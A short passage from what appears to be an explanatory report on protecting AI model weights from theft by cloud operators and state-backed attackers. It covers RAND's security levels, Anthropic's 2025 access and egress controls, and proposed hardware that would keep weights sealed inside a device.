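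A cloud operator doesn't correspond to a single level. A dishonest contractor belongs around level 3, but a cloud company acting for a powerful government would have that government's resources as well as legitimate access to the building. A developer worried about such a company needs security close to level 5, which RAND judged in 2024 would take years of work and help from national security agencies to reach.

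In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for its most capable model at the time, with more than 100 controls. These included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A cap on outgoing data is a good defence against theft over the network, since copying a 1,000 GB model at 1 GB an hour would take about six weeks. The cap does not stop an operator from recording the data on its own equipment inside the building. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and excluded from their scope state programmes that specifically target the company.

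The products announced for 2026 mostly extend encryption to more links, as in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack. RAND's proposals for level 5 go further and include a device that would keep a model's weights inside and output only the model's answers, much as a hardware security module protects a key. It would need encrypted memory with freshness, an interface as restricted as GuardNN's, and an enclosure that could dissipate the heat. Nobody appears to have built one for a large language model.
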